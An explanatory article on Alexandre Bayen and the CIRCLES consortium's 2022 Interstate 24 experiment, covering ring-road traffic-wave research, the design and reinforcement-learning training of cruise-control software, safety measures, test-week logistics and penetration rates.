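# Alexandre Bayen and the CIRCLES 100-vehicle traffic experiment on Interstate 24

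## The problem, the people and the goal

In the week of 14 to 18 November 2022, a consortium of American universities put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars drove among ordinary commuters, and their software set speeds to damp stop-and-go traffic instead of passing it on. The consortium, CIRCLES, wanted to find out whether a few such cars can save fuel for everyone on the road. Alexandre Bayen, a professor of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, helped found CIRCLES and led the project.

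### How a stop-and-go wave forms

A stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road and can form without an accident or obstacle. When a driver in dense traffic touches the brakes, the driver behind takes a moment to react. The gap between them shrinks, so the second driver has to brake a little harder than the first. Each driver behind brakes harder still, until a car some way back stops. Cars then leave the front of the band while others join the rear, so the band moves backwards even though no car does. Drivers who accelerate out of it too quickly soon catch up with the car ahead and have to brake again.

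In light traffic a long gap absorbs the first tap on the brakes. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, describe waves as something that emerges once density passes a critical threshold. Lane changes often trigger them, but they also form without any. Traffic engineers capture this with car-following models, which give each car's acceleration as a function of three things its driver can see:

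$$a = f(h, \dot{h}, v)$$

Here $h$ is the gap to the car ahead, $\dot{h}$ is the gap's rate of change, and $v$ is the car's speed. Such a model has a solution in which all cars keep the same gap and the same steady speed. In dense traffic that solution is unstable, so a small deviation grows from car to car until the line settles into a repeating wave.

The wave wastes fuel because braking turns a car's kinetic energy into heat, and the engine then has to burn more fuel to bring the car back up to speed. A car that holds the traffic's average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less fuel and less braking.

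Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a factory system that holds a speed chosen by the driver or, when there is a car ahead, a chosen gap. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the consortium's own account of its test, notes that carmakers design ACC mainly for safety and comfort. The project's final report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, mentions studies that found negative effects of ACC. The consortium therefore overrode the factory logic with its own. A controlled vehicle is one of the 100 test cars while the experimental software sets its speed; a human still steers and can take over. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on a stretch of road that are controlled, and the project depends on that share being small.

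### The ring-road experiment

Experiments on circular tracks gave researchers reason to think that controlling a small share of cars might be enough. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment in which about 20 drivers followed one another around a ring, and traffic waves appeared without a bottleneck. In 2016 an American team repeated the experiment in Arizona and tried to eliminate the waves by controlling one car.

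Stern and colleagues used a single-lane ring 260 metres around, with 21 cars in the first two runs (A and B) and 22 in the third (C). One car was the University of Arizona's CAT Vehicle, which could set its own speed while a trained driver steered. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and plug-in devices logged fuel use. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead". These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing the traffic themselves, so any smoothing had to come from the CAT Vehicle. The instructions may also have made the traffic waves stronger than they would otherwise have been.

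In run A the car used a rule called FollowerStopper. An outside observer supplies a desired speed $U$, and the car drives at $U$ whenever the gap ahead is safe. When both cars move at the same speed, a gap above 6 metres counts as safe and a gap below 4.5 metres commands a stop; in between, the rule blends $U$ with the speed of the car ahead. These limits widen as the car closes in:

$$\Delta x_k = \Delta x_k^0 + \frac{(\Delta v_-)^2}{2d_k}$$

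where $\Delta x_k^0$ is the limit at equal speeds, $\Delta v_-$ the closing speed and $d_k$ a fixed deceleration rate. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second the stopping limit is 7.5 metres and the safe limit 15.

In run B, a trained human drove the CAT Vehicle without automation and tried to hold a speed that an observer had calculated from the previous lap. In run C, the car set its target speed without an observer, using its own average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. It went slightly faster if a long gap opened and followed the car ahead if the gap became short.

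| Run | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel, all cars (litres/100 km) | Throughput (vehicles/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 (−81%) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14%) |
| B: trained human | 2.36 → 1.19 (−50%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+10%) |
| C: self-averaging | 3.85 → 1.74 (−55%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

The spread is the standard deviation of speed, and throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. Each pair of figures compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, which somewhat overstates the controllers' effect. In run A the best period lasted 55 seconds and came only after the researchers had raised $U$ in steps to 7.5 metres per second. When they raised it to 8, faster than the traffic could flow, a wave came back.

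Run C is the least encouraging of the three, and the closest to what a car could do unaided. Before its wave formed, the ring carried 2,160 vehicles an hour at 17.7 litres of fuel per 100 km. The controller removed much of the oscillation and saved a good deal of fuel, but it did not restore the lost flow, and a second wave formed while the controller was running. An experiment can therefore smooth traffic without increasing the flow.

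The hope of controlling traffic with "less than 5%" of its vehicles comes from this ratio of one car in 21 or 22, which is a little under 5 percent. The ring had no ramps and only one lane, though. Stern and colleagues warned that on a motorway other drivers may cut into the large gap in front of a smoothing car, which can start new waves.

### Flow

Bayen did not co-write the ring-road paper. His Berkeley group came to the problem through simulation, using a software tool called Flow. Flow connects the traffic simulator SUMO to programs for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program tries accelerations in the simulator, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, so nobody writes the driving rule by hand.

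In *Flow* (2017), Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues simulated the ring with 22 cars. A standard car-following model with some random noise drove 21 of them, and the RL program drove the last. The program received only its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two. The reward rose with the average speed of all 22 cars and fell with harsh acceleration, but did not directly include fuel use. Training took six hours on three ordinary processors.

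The trained car removed the waves. On a 260-metre ring it brought traffic close to 4.82 metres per second, the steady speed that theory gives for that density, while traffic under FollowerStopper settled at 4.15. The trained car also kept working on rings shorter and longer than those it had trained on, whereas the self-averaging rule from run C did much worse once traffic became denser than its designers had tuned it for. A very small neural network, with two layers of three units each, was enough for this.

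All of these results come from simulations in which the human drivers follow one formula. The learned controller also left larger gaps than the handwritten ones did. Larger gaps do no harm on a single-lane ring, but Wu and colleagues noted that other cars could move into them on a real road. They also avoided waves in both lanes of a two-lane ring, but they used six automated cars out of 44, or nearly 14 percent.

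### Bayen and the case for AI cruise control

Bayen, born in Paris in 1974, studied applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique and earned a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford in 2004. His field is control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and using the measurements to correct it. He joined Berkeley in 2005 and directed its Institute of Transportation Studies from 2014 to 2021. He now directs CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre, and is associate provost for the Berkeley Space Center.

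His earlier work led fairly directly to CIRCLES. In 2008 his team worked with Nokia to monitor traffic using the GPS receivers in a small number of drivers' phones instead of sensors fixed to the road. Bayen published part of this line of research with two of the ring-road scientists. Stern and colleagues cite the research as their model, reasoning that if 3 to 5 percent of vehicles are enough to measure traffic, a similar share may be enough to control it.

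Bayen explained the idea in a 2018 announcement by Berkeley Lab, the national laboratory where he also holds a post. He said human drivers on a ring produce stop-and-go oscillation in less than a minute because each accelerates to catch up with the car ahead, which amplifies the disturbance. An automated car can hold back and act as a "flow pacifier". He expected flow smoothing to be standard practice within ten years, as more automated vehicles came onto the road.

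The first half of this is well supported, since ring experiments show that ordinary reactions are enough to cause waves, although merges and lane changes also contribute on a real motorway. The second half needs qualifying. According to the laboratory's announcement, the oscillations vanished as soon as the Arizona team switched on the automation, but in run A the wave weakened over several minutes. The ring experiment also didn't use AI in the sense of a trained program. Vanderbilt University's press release *World's largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022) refers to an "AI system" on the ring, but runs A and C used short handwritten formulas and run B used a person watching a speedometer. The hoped-for advantage of RL was a controller that could cope with changing traffic without retuning, and in 2018 the evidence for this came from simulation.

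### The consortium

CIRCLES stands for Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing. A CAV is a connected and automated vehicle, and "Lagrangian" means that the control moves with the traffic, unlike a signal on a ramp. Berkeley Lab was already using the name in 2018 for a project under Bayen. The consortium dates from 2019, when, according to Lee and colleagues, Bayen joined forces with four leaders of the ring-road work: Benedetto Piccoli, Benjamin Seibold, Jonathan Sprinkle and Daniel Work. Maria Laura Delle Monache, who had also worked on the ring road, and the engineer Jonathan Lee, both at Berkeley, joined soon afterwards.

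Berkeley led the project and contributed Flow and experience with RL. Piccoli at Rutgers University–Camden and Seibold at Temple University are mathematicians; Seibold had studied phantom jams since 2009. Sprinkle, a specialist in computer control of vehicles, was at the University of Arizona when the project began and later moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville. Work, a civil engineer, was already at Vanderbilt, close to the stretch of Interstate 24 where a new camera system, I-24 MOTION, would record the traffic. The Tennessee Department of Transportation manages that corridor, and its director of traffic operations, Brad Freeze, was on the research team.

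The fleet consisted of Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and General Motors' Cadillac XT5s. Engineers from all three companies co-authored the consortium's paper, and Toyota and General Motors also supported the test. Nissan studied how to build the technology into its cars, but in *AI-powered cruise control can stop 'phantom traffic jams' before they start*, Gastelu quotes the company's Liam Pedersen as calling it "not yet planned for product".

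Most of the known funding was federal. The Department of Energy provided $3.5 million under an agreement that ran from January 2020 to December 2023, and $875,000 of it went to the University of Arizona, according to the university's *UA Engineers Collaborate on $3.5M DOE Traffic-Flow Project* (2020). The National Science Foundation, which had paid for the ring-road experiment, and the US Department of Transportation also supported the work.

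Sources differ on who led the project. The CIRCLES Consortium's *Our Mission* lists Bayen as principal investigator and the other six as co-principal investigators. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page names Work as lead for the same federal award, alongside Sprinkle and Craig Philip. All three are at Vanderbilt, so the page probably describes that university's share of the project. Another Vanderbilt page names Bayen as lead, and Berkeley is the research organisation on the final report to the Department of Energy. The evidence suggests that Bayen led the whole project, although the original road experiment was the work of others.

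### The 10 percent goal

On its website, the CIRCLES Consortium states that reducing phantom jams in real traffic "could provide ≥10% energy savings". According to the University of Arizona's announcement, automating fewer than 5 percent of vehicles should yield an energy gain above 10 percent, shared by all vehicles in the flow. That is far below the roughly 40 percent of the best ring-road run, but a lower figure is sensible for a highway with ramps, multiple lanes and drivers who can go where they like. The cars "will not eliminate congestion", Seibold said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency*.

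The goal of cutting total fuel consumption by 10 percent is demanding. Suppose 5 percent of the cars are controlled vehicles and each saves a fifth of its fuel. If all cars normally burn about the same amount, total consumption falls by 1 percent. The other 9 points have to come from people driving as usual behind the controlled vehicles. Fuel readings from the 100 test cars alone therefore cannot show whether the experiment met its goal.

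To meet the goal, the consortium would have to show that all vehicles on the stretch together used at least 10 percent less fuel per mile than they would have used on the same morning without the controllers. On the ring, the researchers could watch the same drivers with control off and then on, a few minutes apart. They could not do this on a motorway, so they would need to compare the results with other periods of similar demand, weather and accidents, and with enough of them to distinguish a 10 percent saving from the ordinary variation between mornings. They would also have to measure throughput, because the researchers had already seen in run C that fuel use can fall while the road carries fewer cars.

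## Designing and training the controllers

A car has to slow down before it reaches a wave to save fuel for everyone behind it, but its factory radar measures the vehicle directly ahead, and the wave may be a mile further on. The consortium therefore built a two-layer control system called the MegaController. On a central server, a program called the Speed Planner estimates traffic speeds along the corridor and sends target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. In each car, a vehicle controller turns the target speed and the car's sensor readings into driving commands. The cars do not communicate with one another.

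This arrangement leaves the heavy computing to the server, which updates its plan about once a minute, while the cars can react within a fraction of a second. The designers agreed in advance what data would pass between the parts, so that they could replace one part without rewriting the others. Lee and colleagues chose this design because their team included specialists in several kinds of control who wanted to try different methods, and because the three car models accepted different commands. They also expected that they would not learn how traffic responded until they had many cars on the road, very close to the final test. With interchangeable parts, they could choose a controller using data less than 24 hours old.

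### From traffic data to target speeds

INRIX, a company that sells live traffic data, supplied average speeds across all lanes for segments of the interstate about half a mile long. The speeds were updated every minute but were about three minutes old, and sometimes as much as ten. Such data are good enough for choosing a route but poor for controlling a car. A wave moving backwards at 12 miles per hour travels 0.6 miles in three minutes, so it may be in a different segment by the time its data arrive.

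The test cars supplied fresher information, each reporting its speed and position every second. Because the drivers kept to assigned lanes, the reports also showed how speeds differed between lanes. At each update, the Speed Planner uses recent INRIX data to predict current speeds, then combines the prediction with the last 60 seconds of reports from the cars. Where the two overlap, the cars' reports take precedence.

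The program next smooths this estimate. The target speed at position $x$ is the average speed over a stretch of length $w$ ahead:

$$v_{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{w}\int_x^{x+w} v(s)\,ds$$

If traffic moves at 60 miles per hour in the first half of that stretch and at 20 in the second, the target is 40. A car that follows this target slows down early and opens a gap, which it can close while the vehicles ahead stop and start.

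At a standing bottleneck, traffic slows at a fixed place, such as a stretch where many cars merge and leave, so the Speed Planner takes a further step. It marks out a buffer zone upstream and lowers the target speeds there so that cars arrive more evenly. The designers used RL for this step too, with a mathematical model of traffic density. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole scheme as a "Lagrangian variable speed limit", a speed limit that moves with the cars.

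### What each car allowed

The Toyota RAV4 accepted acceleration commands, which its electronics carried out with the throttle and brakes. This gave the software fairly direct control but bypassed the acceleration commands of the factory safety systems, so the designers had to write their own protection against rear-end collisions and response to cars cutting in.

On the Nissan Rogue and Cadillac XT5, the software could change only the two ACC settings that a driver controls with buttons on the steering wheel, the maximum speed and the gap to the car ahead. The gap had three steps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The Rogue did not accept commands inserted into its internal network, so the engineers built a circuit board that imitated the electrical signal of a button press.

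The software could not read the radar's distance measurements on every car model. The designers therefore built an ACC-based controller that instead used a yes-or-no signal for whether the car had detected a vehicle within about 80 metres. Losing the distance measurements was a major drawback for a program meant to manage gaps, but the controller could run on many more cars. In the final test, 97 of the 100 cars ran the ACC-based RL controller.

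### Training on recorded drives

The Berkeley group's earlier tool, Flow, could simulate whole roads, but a realistic model of Interstate 24 would have needed thousands of vehicles and extensive calibration. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler simulator. The consortium had recorded the speed of an instrumented car on the interstate, and the training mainly used 60 westbound drives totaling 8.8 hours. In the simulator, a lead vehicle replays one of these drives on a single lane. One controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers follow it, so the penetration rate is 4 percent.

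The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed they would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap and $s^*$ the gap they want. The desired gap grows with speed and with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The constants $s_0$, $T$, $a_{\max}$ and $b$ set the minimum gap, the time gap, the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate. The researchers chose values that make traffic unstable below 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour), so waves from the recording grow as they pass down the line of cars unless the controlled car absorbs them.

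The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A neural network called the policy takes in the car's observations and produces a command. After a batch of simulated driving, PPO compares the reward each command earned with the reward a second network had predicted, and adjusts the policy to favor commands that earned more than predicted. PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy, since a large change based on one unrepresentative batch could undo earlier progress.

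Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe the acceleration-based version in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on only four drives, all with plenty of waves, because there is nothing to smooth in free-flowing traffic. They cut these drives into 50-second pieces and kept six other drives for evaluation. The policy had four layers of 64 units, and training took about six hours on 90 processors.

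For the ACC-based version, the simulator also needed a model of how factory ACC responds to its settings. The consortium fitted one to a Nissan Leaf and assumed it was close enough for the other cars, including the Rogues that the trained network later drove. More broadly, the simulator's lead vehicle replayed its recording regardless of what happened behind it, and there was only one lane, so training could not show how drivers in neighbouring lanes would respond.

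### What the reward measured

The consortium wanted better fuel economy for all the traffic over a whole drive. That gives one number at the end of thousands of steps, which tells the training algorithm very little about which commands helped. Jang and colleagues instead scored every step. Their first reward was

$$r = -c_0 E - c_1 a^2$$

where $E$ is the controlled car's rate of fuel use, $a$ its acceleration, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are weights.

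A car scores best under this formula by stopping, even though it then gets zero miles per gallon. An engine burns the least fuel per second when it idles, and a stationary car has no acceleration. In training, the simulated cars opened huge gaps and also crashed, because crashing let them avoid further penalties.

The researchers then added a constant reward for each step and a penalty for gaps outside an allowed range. Crashes continued, and even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The big improvement came when they replaced the controlled car's fuel use with the average for all 25 vehicles and made the simulated runs longer. The crashes and the stopping disappeared, and fuel economy for the whole line rose by 20 percent. The car still stayed at the largest gap the rules allowed, so they added a small charge for the gap itself. The full reward for the acceleration-based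 controller became

$$r = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i - c_2a^2 - c_3\,\mathbf{1}[h\notin(h_{\min},h_{\max})] - c_4\frac{h}{v}$$

The first term penalizes the average fuel use of the $n$ vehicles, and the second penalizes harsh acceleration. The third is a fixed penalty that applies when the gap $h$ leaves its allowed range; $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The last term penalizes the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by speed.

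Lichtlé and colleagues set the fixed penalty $c_3$ to 0.6 and the time-gap coefficient $c_4$ to 0.005. At 20 metres per second, a 60-metre gap is 3 seconds long and adds a penalty of 0.015 per step. At the maximum gap allowed at that speed, 120 metres, the time-gap penalty is 0.03. Beyond that distance, the fixed penalty adds another 0.6 and a separate rule forces the car to accelerate. The time-gap penalty applies only above 1 metre per second, so it does not discourage a stopped car from staying stopped. The fixed penalty and the forced acceleration do, once the vehicle ahead has pulled far enough away.

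Limiting gaps also helps maintain throughput. Lichtlé and colleagues found that larger maximum gaps saved more fuel but reduced throughput, a trade-off that also appeared in one of the ring-road runs.

The ACC-based controller used a slightly different reward:

$$r = 1 - c_1a^2 - c_2(v-v_{\text{sp}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i - c_4\,\mathbf{1}[h\le h_{\min}\ \text{or}\ h\ge h_{\max}]$$

The constant 1 rewards the car for continuing to drive. The new term penalises the square of the difference between the car's speed $v$ and the Speed Planner's target $v_{\text{sp}}$, so stopping in moving traffic incurs a large penalty. If the target is 20 metres per second, the penalty for a stationary car is 400 times $c_2$. The other terms again cover acceleration, average fuel use and gaps outside the allowed range. The simulator can score the gap even though the network never receives it.

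In a real car, fuel use jumps when the gears change, so a program that minimises it may learn an unsteady way of driving that exploits one model's gearbox. For the fuel term, Jang and colleagues therefore used a smoothed energy model in which steady driving uses the least fuel over a given distance.

### The failsafe, worked through

The acceleration-based controller had a rule that overrode the neural network when the gap became too short. It starts from the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, and brakes when this falls below 6 seconds. With the true closing speed, the rule would be useless when both cars drive equally fast, because the closing speed is then zero and even a 1-metre gap would count as safe. The designers therefore exaggerated the speed of the controlled car:

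$$v_{\text{diff}} = \left[v\left(1+\frac{4}{30}\right)+1\right]-v_{\text{lead}}, \qquad h_{\min}=6\,v_{\text{diff}}$$

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. The formula treats the controlled car as if it were going 30 × 34/30 + 1 = 35 metres per second. That is 5 more than the speed of the car ahead, so the controlled car brakes when the gap falls below 6 × 5 = 30 metres, the distance it covers in one second. If the car ahead slows to 25 metres per second, the difference becomes 10 and the braking threshold rises to 60 metres.

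When the failsafe rule triggers, it commands a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The rule was mainly meant to produce sensible behaviour during training, and Lichtlé and colleagues added a separate safety program when they put this controller on a road. The 97 cars with the ACC-based RL controller did not depend on the failsafe rule, because their factory ACC managed the distance to the car ahead.

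### Joining two controllers

Before the test, the consortium compared 12 vehicle controllers, each with two versions of the Speed Planner. Five of the 12 used RL and the others followed handwritten rules. A good candidate had to save fuel in a stop-and-go wave, raise throughput at a bottleneck and do no harm in free-flowing traffic. No single RL network did all of this well. Jang and colleagues give these simulated results at 4 percent penetration, with the two figures in each cell referring to the two Speed Planner versions:

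| Traffic and controller | Miles per gallon | Fuel saved | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 37.92 | – | 40.1 |
| Wave, low-speed RL | 46.51 / 49.36 | 18.5% / 23.2% | 39.5 / 39.3 |
| Wave, high-speed RL | 37.39 / 36.90 | −1.4% / −2.8% | 40.2 / 40.3 |
| Wave, combined | 45.96 / 49.22 | 17.5% / 23.0% | 39.3 / 39.2 |
| Free flow, no control | 36.85 | – | 71.9 |
| Free flow, low-speed RL | 49.22 / 52.25 | 25.1% / 29.5% | 52.1 / 47.3 |
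| Free flow, combined | 36.84 / 36.78 | 0.0% / −0.2% | 72.1 / 72.2 |

Fuel use per mile is the inverse of miles per gallon, so the share saved is one minus the old figure divided by the new one. For the low-speed controller in a wave:

$$1-\frac{37.92}{46.51}=18.5\%, \qquad 1-\frac{37.92}{49.36}=23.2\%$$

The same results would sound better expressed as increases in miles per gallon, which would be 22.7 and 30.2 percent.

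The low-speed controller also saved fuel in free-flowing traffic, but only by slowing it down. Average speed fell from 71.9 miles per hour to 52.1 (28 percent) with one Speed Planner and to 47.3 (34 percent) with the other. Drivers would be unlikely to accept that on an open road. The high-speed controller kept up with free-flowing traffic but was useless in a wave. The designers combined the two, using the low-speed network below 60 miles per hour and the high-speed network above. At the simulated bottleneck, the combined controller raised throughput by about 15 percent and cut fuel use by about 3 percent.

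The comparison gives some support for RL over handwritten rules. In the wave, the best handwritten controller saved 15 percent of fuel with one Speed Planner and 12 percent with the other, less than the combined RL controller saved. It also slowed free-flowing traffic by about 15 percent. At the bottleneck, though, several handwritten controllers saved more fuel than the combined RL controller.

The wave figures are also close to a best case. In another simulation based on congested traffic from Interstate 24, the combined controller raised miles per gallon by 9.1 percent (8.3 percent less fuel), just short of the project's goal. Results for the acceleration-based controller varied just as widely. Lichtlé and colleagues found that it raised miles per gallon by 4 to 20 percent across the six evaluation drives when 4 percent of vehicles used it. When they let simulated cars change lanes, the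 best result fell from 20.0 to 15.4 percent, and throughput on that drive was 5 percent lower than without control.

The Speed Planner's contribution is less clear. Without it, the acceleration-based controller's gain on the best drive, with no lane changes, fell from 20.0 to 16.9 percent, so most of the benefit came from responding to the car ahead. The ACC-based controller had no distance reading, so it probably depended more on the server.

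### What safety rested on

Factory ACC was the main protection in the cars that ran the ACC-based controller. The network could select a speed setting and one of three gaps, but the manufacturer's system still controlled acceleration and braking. Even a bad setting from the network was one that a driver could have selected with the buttons.

The researchers further restricted the speed setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second. Every setting also had to be between 20 and 73 miles per hour. When the car averaged less than 15, the setting was therefore always 20, and the network could influence only the gap. Away from the highway, the software reverted to ordinary ACC. As a final safeguard, the driver could take over at any time.

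For the learned controller, Jang and colleagues describe extensive simulation, test drives and checks that the network gave the same outputs in the car as on the training computer. These tests found and fixed many bugs, but they are not a proof that the network always behaves safely. The handwritten controller for the RAV4 does come with a mathematical argument. Lee and colleagues define a safe speed

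$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{2B\left(h-s_0+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2B_{\text{lead}}}\right)}$$

where $B$ and $B_{\text{lead}}$ are the strongest braking of the controlled car and the car ahead, $h$ is the gap and $s_0$ a safety margin. Squaring and rearranging shows what this means: the controlled car's stopping distance, $v^2/2B$, must fit within the gap minus the margin, plus the stopping distance of the car ahead. The controller never accelerates by more than

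$$a_{\text{safe}}=-k(v-v_{\text{safe}})+\dot v_{\text{safe}}$$

with $k$ positive. It follows that $v-v_{\text{safe}}$ cannot rise from below zero to above it, so a car that starts below its safe speed stays below it.

This guarantee holds only if the sensors are accurate, the car carries out each command exactly, and the car ahead brakes no harder than the formula assumes. The formula must also assume that the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the controlled car. The guarantee can fail when another vehicle cuts in closely, because the gap suddenly shrinks and the controlled car may already be above its new safe speed.

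*Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), a paper from outside the consortium, proposes a mathematical filter that keeps an RL program within a set of collision-free states, whatever the program has learned. Factory ACC did a similar job in the Rogues, but the CIRCLES researchers had only an approximate model of how it worked, so they had to rely on the manufacturer's engineering instead of their own proof of safety.

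## Running the test week and measuring the traffic

The consortium prepared for three years to put its cars on the road for five mornings, in an operation the team called the MegaVanderTest. The operation followed trials with four cars and with ten cars in 2021. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

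### Fitting out the cars

The fleet consisted of 97 Nissan Rogues and three other cars, a mix of Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s, according to Lee and colleagues. In an early press article, *CIRCLES consortium conducts artificial intelligence test to reduce vehicle traffic*, Brook-Jones (2022) wrongly described the fleet as "100 Nissan Rogue vehicles", although Vanderbilt University had named Toyota and General Motors as partners before the test.

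Most of the cars had to go back to the manufacturer afterwards, so the engineers fitted only equipment they could remove. Each car received a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that ran the vehicle controller. A custom circuit board connected it to the car's internal network. The engineers also installed a backup battery, a GPS receiver, a mobile hotspot and dashcams. To reach the wiring they had to take out the centre console, and the first car took one person about five hours. Fitting out the fleet took weeks, but removing everything took two days because each volunteer repeated one small task on every car. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of the equipment at less than 3 percent of a car's retail price.

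Spending one minute checking each of the 100 cars would take nearly two hours, and at most four people on site knew enough to repair the whole system. The team therefore wrote a program that reported the state of each car's equipment to headquarters five times a minute. Staff watched a colour-coded list and let a car leave only when every item was green.

### Drivers, routes and lanes

The consortium hired more than 150 drivers, including security guards, delivery drivers, people from local colleges and relatives of the team. Their training centred on four instructions, known as SNAP and listed in order of priority: safety, navigation (stay on the route), ACC (switch on cruise control when it is safe) and position (stay in the assigned lane). The training ended with a practice lap on the interstate.

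Staff arrived at the field headquarters beside the interstate by 5:00 each morning, and drivers arrived by 5:30. After a licence check and a safety briefing, the first drivers left at 6:00, so that most cars would be on their routes by 7:30. The drivers did laps for about two hours. Those who wanted a break returned to the car park, where someone else took over the car. After the break they might get a different car in a different lane, so each car had a note of its lane in it.

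The planners first intended all 100 cars to circle between exits 66 and 57. A lap would take about 34 minutes, so the fleet would send about 176 cars an hour (100 × 60/34) through the traffic lights at each end. At exit 57, one left turn already carried 355 vehicles an hour. Increasing that by half could have caused a queue reaching back onto the interstate. The planners therefore split the fleet between an "orange" route (exits 64 to 57) and a "yellow" route (exits 66 to 60), which overlapped where they wanted the most test cars.

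Under the plan, cars left headquarters at regular intervals, alternating between the two routes. They kept to lanes 2, 3 and 4, leaving the far-left carpool lane free, and changed lanes on the test stretch only to leave the interstate. They still did not stay evenly spaced. Nice and colleagues measured density over tenths of a mile and found a peak of more than 26 test cars per mile, which means two or three cars within a tenth of a mile.

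Once drivers had reached their lane on the westbound side, towards Nashville, they switched on the experimental system as they would ordinary cruise control. The software controlled the car only if the central server had authorised it and the car had a live connection. If the connection failed or the controller program crashed, factory ACC took over. Drivers usually switched the system off as they prepared to leave the interstate.

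### Mileage and software

Over the week, the fleet recorded 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours, or about two hours per car per morning at an average of 22 miles per hour. The total includes driving on factory ACC or without cruise control, so the distance driven under experimental control was shorter. Nice and colleagues count five days of driving, as does *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), while Ameli and colleagues count four experiments, perhaps because they leave out one morning.

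The team kept changing the software. Nice and colleagues report tens of versions, of which 19 ran on at least 10 cars and six on at least 50. Each car checked for an update whenever someone switched it on. Researchers could examine a morning's data, try a revised controller on a few cars that afternoon and install it across the fleet for the next day. They also made some urgent changes during the morning runs. Different cars could run different versions at the same time.

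This helped the team get a complicated system working within a week, but it made the results harder to compare because the five mornings were not repetitions of one experiment. If traffic flowed better on Thursday than on Wednesday, the cause could be the new software or different traffic. Comparing versions within one morning is also difficult, because all the cars shared the same road. A wave that one version has weakened travels back to cars running another version, which then have an easier task.

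The share of time the controllers were on also changed, rising from 38 percent on Wednesday 16 November to 78 percent on Thursday 17 November, according to Lee and colleagues. They attribute the rise to drivers being more comfortable with the system and to the cars receiving traffic information more reliably.

### The penetration rate on the road

The planners estimated the penetration rate from the time a car takes to drive a lap. They first estimated 42 minutes for the orange route. At that pace, a car passes a given point 60/42 = 1.43 times an hour, so 100 cars would make about 143 passes an hour.

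The actual number was slightly higher. Nice and colleagues show 323 westbound runs by test cars between 7:00 and 9:00, or one every 22 seconds. In heavy congestion, the westbound lanes carry 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour, which gives

$$\frac{323/2}{8000}=2.0\%, \qquad \frac{323/2}{6000}=2.7\%$$

Nice and colleagues report these rates for Friday 18 November. The test cars used only three of the four lanes, so if traffic was spread evenly, the rate in those lanes was a third higher, 2.7 to 3.6 percent.

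Counting the vehicles along a stretch of road gives the same answer. If 7,000 vehicles an hour pass at 30 miles per hour, five miles of road hold about 1,170 vehicles. Test cars 22 seconds apart are about 300 metres apart at that speed, so the same five miles hold 27 of them, or 2.3 percent of the traffic. At any moment, most of the fleet is elsewhere, driving back east, waiting at traffic lights or changing drivers. In each of the three lanes, the test cars are about 900 metres apart, whereas the ring road had one controlled car for every 260 metres of lane.

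These figures count test cars whether or not the experimental software was setting their speed. Nice and colleagues found that no more than 58 westbound cars were under active control at any one time. If as many test cars passed on Wednesday and Thursday as on Friday, the share of time the controllers were on each day implies a true penetration rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 percent on Wednesday and 1.6 to 2.1 percent on Thursday.

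The published figures therefore differ mainly because they count different things:

| Rate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 5% | The ring road's one car in 21 or 22, and the upper limit in the project's early plans |
| 4% | The share in the simulations used to train and compare controllers |
| 1–3% | The rate the team expected on the interstate |
| 2.0–2.7% | Test cars as a share of traffic in all four lanes |
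| 2.7–3.6% | Test cars as a share of traffic in the three lanes they used |
| 0.8–2.1% | Cars under active control in all four lanes, estimated for 16 and 17 November |

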